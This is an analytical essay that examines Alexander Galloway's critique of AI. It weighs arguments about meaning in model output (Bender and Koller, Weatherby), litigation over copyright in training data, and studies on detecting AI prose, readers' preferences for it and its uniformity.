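Khaitan and colleagues had the proofs for the nine solutions checked in Lean, so they did not have to trust the model. Lean is a programming language in which a proof is a series of formal steps. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules, regardless of how plausible the argument sounds or whether a person or a language model wrote it.

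Galloway claimed that nothing in the model can confirm or deny a statement. A proof checker such as Lean doesn't strictly refute this, because it is outside the model, but people use models and proof checkers together. A mathematician's memory doesn't guarantee truth either, which is why mathematicians write proofs down and show them to colleagues.

Developers can also use the checker in training. The model attempts a problem many times, and the training procedure makes attempts like the ones the checker accepts more likely. Tests that compare a program's output with the correct output can do the same for code. The blogger deontologistics speculates that such training helps a model distinguish what a sentence implies from what it merely brings to mind. This training arguably falls under Galloway's exception for retraining, but it doesn't require a human editor to correct each mistake, and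 with a good enough checker the exception can cover a whole field.

Khaitan and colleagues clearly state the limits of this guarantee. Lean certifies the formal statement, which may not be what the researchers meant to ask. Two of the model's answers were correct as written but relied on conditions being missing from the researchers' wording, so they counted neither as a solution. In one, setting a quantity to zero left an equation that imposed no real constraint. For some harder results, the researchers also had to assume geometric facts that Lean's mathematical library can't yet express.

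To check that the formal statements matched the originals, they had one language model translate the Lean code back into English and another compare the translation with the source. This caught two mistakes in earlier drafts. Although Lean had settled whether the proof was valid, they still relied on language models to check what the statements meant. There is no equivalent of Lean for most of what people ask chatbots about, such as history, politics or whether a poem is any good.

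### Nihilism and the octopus

Galloway's charge that AI output is meaningless comes from the critic David Golumbia, who had recently written that AI is inherently nihilistic. By nihilism Golumbia meant giving up on the promise of being human. Galloway quotes Golumbia's claim that AI projects exist to spread "nihilism and despair" about human abilities. Galloway agrees, and says that this corporate nihilism differs from the kind he likes himself.

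As a claim about what AI projects are *for*, this needs evidence about the people who run them, and Galloway offers none. It is more plausible as a claim about effects, since a translator or illustrator may well despair at what a machine can now do. But that despair doesn't show that the output is meaningless. If anything, it suggests the output has meaning, because a machine that produced gibberish wouldn't make anyone despair about writing.

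Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make a much more careful argument, which Galloway doesn't cite. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to convey. To understand an expression is to recover the intent from it. They conclude that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn this relation, however much text it is trained on, because the text contains expressions but not intents.

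They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and eventually starts replying as if it were one of them. It can manage small talk, and when the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" without knowing what a coconut or a rope is. But when she is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help her. Bender and Koller gave the bear request to GPT-2, an early language model, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

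Current chatbots handle the bear example far better, but that doesn't refute the argument, partly because they no longer fit its premise. Bender and Koller say it doesn't cover systems whose training data include some link to meaning, and they concede that even a collection of computer code might provide a partial link if it contains tests pairing inputs with outputs. Developers now train models on captioned images, human ratings and the results of running code. How much meaning this supplies is an open question, but the models no longer learn from form alone. Bender's position has hardly changed. In her 2026 lecture she still maintained that "the meaning is not in the text" and that people make it together.

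Bender and Koller's argument also doesn't support fractal failure. They distinguish a speaker's intent from conventional meaning, which is what an expression contributes across all its contexts, and they assume that someone can test conventional meanings for truth. On their account, the octopus means nothing by its messages, but the islander can still read them as English and find out whether they are true.

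Other critics reject the demand for something behind the words. *Does Writing have a Future?* calls Bender's insistence on real-world referents logocentric, a term for treating words as stand-ins for a more fundamental reality. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023), in *ChatGPT*, argue that both dismissals of the chatbot and claims that it is sentient depend on Plato's division between appearance and reality. They prefer to describe people, language and technology as joint authors. This objection could also be raised against Galloway's claim that AI's successes aren't "real or true in any proper sense". But the distinction is hard to abandon entirely, because a reference invented by a chatbot looks like a real one, and the reader needs to know whether the book exists.

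### Weatherby's structuralist reply

Weatherby tries to explain how a model's output could be meaningful without a mind behind it. *Language Machines* (2025) draws on the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, for whom a word gets its value from its differences from all the other words in the language. On this view, the system of signs comes first and makes reference and intent possible. Weatherby told Manley that a large language model compresses a huge amount of text into something much like such a system, so its output is real language, though he does not claim that the model is intelligent.

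He criticizes what he calls remainder humanism, the habit of conceding that machines can do something while insisting that people do it better or more truly. Each time machines improve, humanists have less left to defend. Golumbia's appeal to the promise of the human seems open to this criticism, as does Galloway's endorsement of it.

Weatherby's evidence is mixed. He argues that the models have captured language along its most essential axis because nobody can reliably distinguish their text from human text. Bender and Koller can reply that the islander couldn't tell either, and that she supplied all the meaning herself. Deontologistics describes better evidence. Two networks that start from different random numbers and train on the same text tend to arrive at the same *relative* positions for words, although the absolute positions differ. That is close to what Saussure's theory would predict.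 Kirschenbaum (2025), in *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines*, adds that the book seems to treat Indo-European languages as language in general, and that it takes its examples only from English and German.

None of this shows that a model's output can be true. In deontologistics' summary, Weatherby thinks that in a model's output, much as in poetry, the coherence of a message takes priority over its correspondence to the world, and suggests that "large literary machines" might be a better name for the models. On this reading, Weatherby answers the charge of meaninglessness but concedes much of Galloway's claim of absolute failure. The reviewer objects that Saussure starts from single signs, whereas only whole propositions can be true or false, so a theory of meaning must also explain inference.

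Weatherby also offers a different way to think about ideology. Galloway can fairly call AI "hyper-ideological" in the sense that training works on surface material such as text and images. But his further claim that AI disavows the conditions behind that material is odd, because disavowing something normally requires some awareness of it, and Galloway himself remarks that his term "makes no sense in this framework". A chatbot will also describe the labour and institutions behind its training data if asked. Galloway could reply that this description is only more surface material, but the same would seem to be true of any text, including his own post. The charge of disavowal makes more sense against companies, which can know about those conditions and keep quiet.

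According to deontologistics, Weatherby thinks ideology is already on the surface, in the clichés and stock associations that come most easily in language and frame whatever else people say. For example, "vaxx" turns up near "sheeple", "masking" and "research", and a model trained on enough text can map such clusters. This is surprisingly close to Galloway's hope that AI's room hum will reveal the infrastructure behind it, but Weatherby expects to learn from the models now, while Galloway expects that infrastructure to become visible once little else is left.

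### Whether *Digital Theory* revises the post

Galloway, Weatherby, M. Beatrice Fazi and Matthew Handelman co-wrote the introduction to *Digital Theory*. They reject "analog chauvinism", the belief that continuous, embodied experience is more real than anything digital. They connect this belief with the "antihype" position on AI, which they call a "theoretical cul-de-sac". They argue that this position doesn't take the formal and rational side of the digital seriously enough to counter the dangers of its capitalist form. They also write that refuge in poetry or nature won't save anyone, and they criticise the idea that people could unplug from the digital and return to an untouched reality, because this treats the digital as false consciousness.

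Some of "Normal Science" looks like what the introduction criticises. Galloway dismisses the AI revolution as evangelists' talk, doubts that the room hum can "nourish the soul" and sides with Golumbia on the human. It would be hard to write those passages the same way after signing the introduction.

His main arguments, about judgment, feedback and hidden conditions, are less affected. They don't depend on the analog being superior, since he makes the same point with Lucier's analog piece and Arcangel's digital one. The introduction doesn't mention the post or withdraw anything in it. It also says that its authors have no full consensus on the digital or the analog, so readers can't attribute every sentence to Galloway with equal confidence, although it presents the criticism of antihype as a shared view.

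By 2025 Galloway had probably given up one style of objection to AI but kept his doubts about how it produces meaning. In his own chapter he still holds that digital data can produce meaning only in a circuit with something nondigital. This is in tension with Weatherby's view that the relations among signs are enough to produce meaning.

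## AI writing and art, and the unpaid work in the training data

In "Normal Science" Galloway calls AI extractive, but he doesn't say what it extracts or from whom. He was more specific in March 2023, when he talked with Woolbright about piracy and said "It's all stolen." He said the training data are the online content "that we all made over the last twenty years", such as pictures, websites and emails. He said Google and Microsoft couldn't have made it themselves, and he was sure they would do without the public if they could. He also mentioned the content moderators who clean the material up and "aren't paid very much".

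"Stolen" doesn't describe users' unpaid work or moderators' low-paid work very well. Copying an image doesn't take it from its owner, and the moderators' complaint is about wages. A Marxist case against AI companies doesn't have to claim theft, because Marx, whom Galloway draws on elsewhere, thought employers profited from labour even when they paid the going rate.

Later in the interview Galloway gives what seems a better description. He says that cloud companies and platforms privatise things, sometimes by exploiting a commons and sometimes by taking individual property, and that people then pay rent to regain access. This could also support the post's claim that "less and less is replenished", but only if copying makes people produce less. For example, people might stop answering questions on a public forum because everyone now asks a chatbot. Galloway doesn't argue in the post or the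 interview that copying has this effect.

Woolbright suggested that using AI was a "good citizen version of piracy", a kind of stealing that no longer feels like stealing. Galloway replied that at best it was a way to take back a little value. Someone who uses ChatGPT to write a cover letter gets something back from a product that their own old posts may have helped build. He compared the situation to *Alien vs. Predator*, where "whoever wins we lose".

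It's a poor form of compensation, because what people get back doesn't depend on what they contributed. Someone who has never posted anything can get as much as someone who has spent twenty years writing encyclopaedia articles. Subscribers also pay for access, which is the rent Galloway complains about.

He doesn't defend copyright either. In the same conversation he says "piracy forever", arguing that people need things they can't afford. This is consistent if he objects to rich companies taking from everyone else. But it makes copyright law an odd test of his claim, even though the courts have mostly treated the question as one of copyright.

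### Whether training is theft in law

American copyright law allows some copying without permission under a doctrine called fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but not facts, ideas or a general style.

The best defence of training relies on that distinction. A developer copies millions of books to learn how words go together, and normally doesn't show the books to anyone. Courts had already accepted similar copying by plagiarism detectors, which store students' essays for comparison, and by libraries that digitised books for search and text analysis. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), the copyright scholar Matthew Sag criticises the judge, who ruled against an AI company, for not engaging with these precedents.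 But a chatbot, unlike a plagiarism detector, can write essays, and whether that difference matters is probably the main legal question.

Three authors sued Anthropic, and in June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on their books was fair use but that keeping more than seven million pirated books in a "central library" was not, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Anthropic faced a trial over the piracy that December, with possible damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and settled for $1.5 billion. Another judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. It pays about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, and AP (2026) reported that authors or publishers had claimed about 91 per cent of them.

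So this money is for the piracy, and doesn't establish that training requires payment. Some authors objected that the sum was too small or that the deal wrongly excluded copyright owners, and others opted out and are suing separately. An Anthropic lawyer said Alsup's ruling on training "remains the law today", but this is too strong, because one trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, another California judge ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, mainly because the authors hadn't shown that the company's models harmed the market for their books. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both decisions depended on the evidence before each judge. The US Copyright Office had concluded in May 2025 that some training may be fair use and some may not.

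The first appeals court to decide a case about AI training ruled the other way. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search engine on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that copyright protected 2,243 of these headnotes and that Ross hadn't made fair use of them. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the judges cared less about the model than about its purpose, which was to compete with Westlaw. The engine found existing court opinions and wrote nothing new. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this wasn't a generative AI case, though copyright lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested in generative AI cases almost immediately.

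Williams (2026) reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that the question was still open in the United States as of 5 November 2026. "All stolen" is therefore wrong as a statement of current law, although it is a fair enough description of the pirated library. The settlement also does nothing for most of the people Galloway had in mind, because it pays for books and not for forum posts or image moderation.

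### Bland work that people can recognise

Galloway also told Woolbright that AI would mostly produce "bland, middle-brow culture" and that most people would find it extremely easy to spot. His example was a picture of an astronaut riding a horse, which can surprise people only so many times before it becomes kitsch.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested how well people spot AI text. They collected 150 articles from American newspapers and magazines and had models write another 150 with the same titles. In a first batch of 60 articles, four people who didn't use language models for writing identified 57 per cent of the AI articles but also labelled about 52 per cent of the human ones as AI. This is close to guessing, yet they were confident in their answers. Five people who often wrote or edited with language models identified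 93 per cent of the AI articles in that batch and rarely mislabelled a human one. The same five then judged all 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong on one.

The experts noticed favourite words such as "vibrant" and "crucial", formulaic structures, and vaguely optimistic endings. So Galloway was right that AI prose has a recognisable style, but in 2025 recognising it took practice. The sample was very small, and Russell and colleagues recruited four of the five experts because these four resembled an early participant who had scored almost perfectly. One expert identified only 17 per cent of the articles by a newer OpenAI model, and none when the researchers told that model to sound more human.

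"Middle-brow" is harder to test, but Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) come close to testing it in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They asked graduates of creative writing programmes and three chatbots to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Readers then compared pairs of passages without knowing which one was by AI. An odds ratio of 1 means no preference, and higher numbers favour the AI. For writing quality, the ratio was 0.13 among 28 readers with creative writing training and 1.82 among 516 other college-educated readers. General readers preferred the AI's prose while trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, which roughly fits the meaning of "middle-brow".

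The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The odds ratios rose to 1.87 and 5.42. Trained readers now chose the AI passage for quality about 58 per cent of the time, and general readers about 70 per cent. An AI detector that had flagged 97 per cent of the earlier chatbot passages flagged only 3 per cent of the new ones. The blandness Galloway noticed therefore seems to come largely from how companies set up their chatbots, and other people can remove it with further training.

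The passages were short, and the human writers were imitating someone else's voice, which isn't how they would normally do their best work. General readers also agreed very little with one another. But the experiment gives unusually direct evidence for the extraction claim. The median cost was $81 per author, about 0.3 per cent of what the human writers would charge for a novel-length manuscript. That excludes the work of turning raw output into a publishable book. Whatever the right legal term, the model got better at replacing these writers' labour by learning from other writers' labour. Chakrabarty and colleagues connect this to the fair use factor about market harm.

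### How similar the models' work is

Passages that are good individually can still be too much alike. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers per model to each. They converted each answer into a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. For 79 per cent of the requests, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe an iPhone case, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

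These numbers exaggerate the sameness. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that the original comparison was with answers to *unrelated* requests, which scored around 0.11. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if they express different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues paired answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of the pairs in one of the original tests, so some of the sameness is real. In their own sample of 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent of the metaphors about time included a river.

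People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a fair test also needs human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from crowd workers, but suspected that a language model had written most of them. This slightly supports Galloway's saturation scenario.

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by ten models with stories amateurs had posted on Reddit in response to the same 44 prompts, using four human stories per prompt. Given a reference story, a judge chose which of two others had the more similar narrative. When a human had written the reference, an automated judge chose another human's story over a model's only 30.8 per cent of the time. In a small check, human judges chose the model's story in 73 per cent of such cases.

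It seems odd that human stories should resemble a machine's more than each other, but averages behave this way. If points are scattered independently around a centre with variance σ², then on average

squared distance from a point to the centre = σ²

squared distance between two points = 2σ²

A story near the centre is therefore closer to most human stories than they are to one another. Thennal D K and Hatzel similarly describe the strongest models as converging on a "mean" narrative. Telling the models what to avoid, or adding randomness, did little to change this. The stories were only 200 to 300 words long, so the result may not hold for longer work, but it is good evidence that the models' writing is "bland".

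### Amateurs and the poor image

Galloway's other forecast was much more cheerful. He told Woolbright that AI might be starting an era of "amateur, vernacular, digital creation", from fan fiction to what Hito Steyerl calls the poor image. It would be trashy, weird and full of remixes, and he bet that "a lot of good stuff" would come out of it.

Steyerl, a German artist and writer, used the term in a 2009 essay, "In Defense of the Poor Image", for the low-resolution pictures and clips that people copy, compress, re-edit and share online. Each copy loses detail, but the copying let people see experimental films that cinemas no longer showed, and viewers became editors and distributors. She was ambivalent about this because advertising and other commerce use the same channels.

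A poor image deteriorates in much the same way as Arcangel's song, yet Galloway expects mush from the song and good work from the poor image. The difference is that people keep altering the poor image. In his post "Normal Science" he left those people out by assuming that AI does all the work, and in the interview he includes them again without mentioning the change. Their jokes, mistakes and local references are new input, so the decline the post describes no longer follows.

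He could reply that there may be more and more work with less and less variety. Some research supports this. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of research on variety in model output, cites a finding that each additional model-written essay adds less that is new to a collection, and that this falls off faster than with human essays. It also reports that text people write with AI is becoming more alike. However, *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that most such experiments leave a person in charge of the writing and use AI for suggestions. Fan communities may work quite differently.

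These experiments measure how similar the works in a whole collection are, while Galloway predicted that some of the trash would be good. A collection of mostly dull pictures can still include a funny one, so the experiments don't really test his prediction.

AI pictures also don't quite fit Steyerl's term "poor image". A poor image is usually a worn copy of something that somebody cared enough to pass on, whereas an AI picture tends to be glossy and has no single original. Steyerl's 2023 essay "Mean Images" gives AI pictures a different name, a play on the statistical mean.

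Amateurs can get past the house style. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking a model to write as a poet known for startling imagery made its metaphors more varied by their numerical measures, though the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. Fine-tuning won over even the trained readers, and at $81 many amateurs could afford it. But it worked by copying everything one author had published, so an amateur who used it would be taking that writer's work without paying for it, which is what Galloway accuses the companies of doing to everyone.
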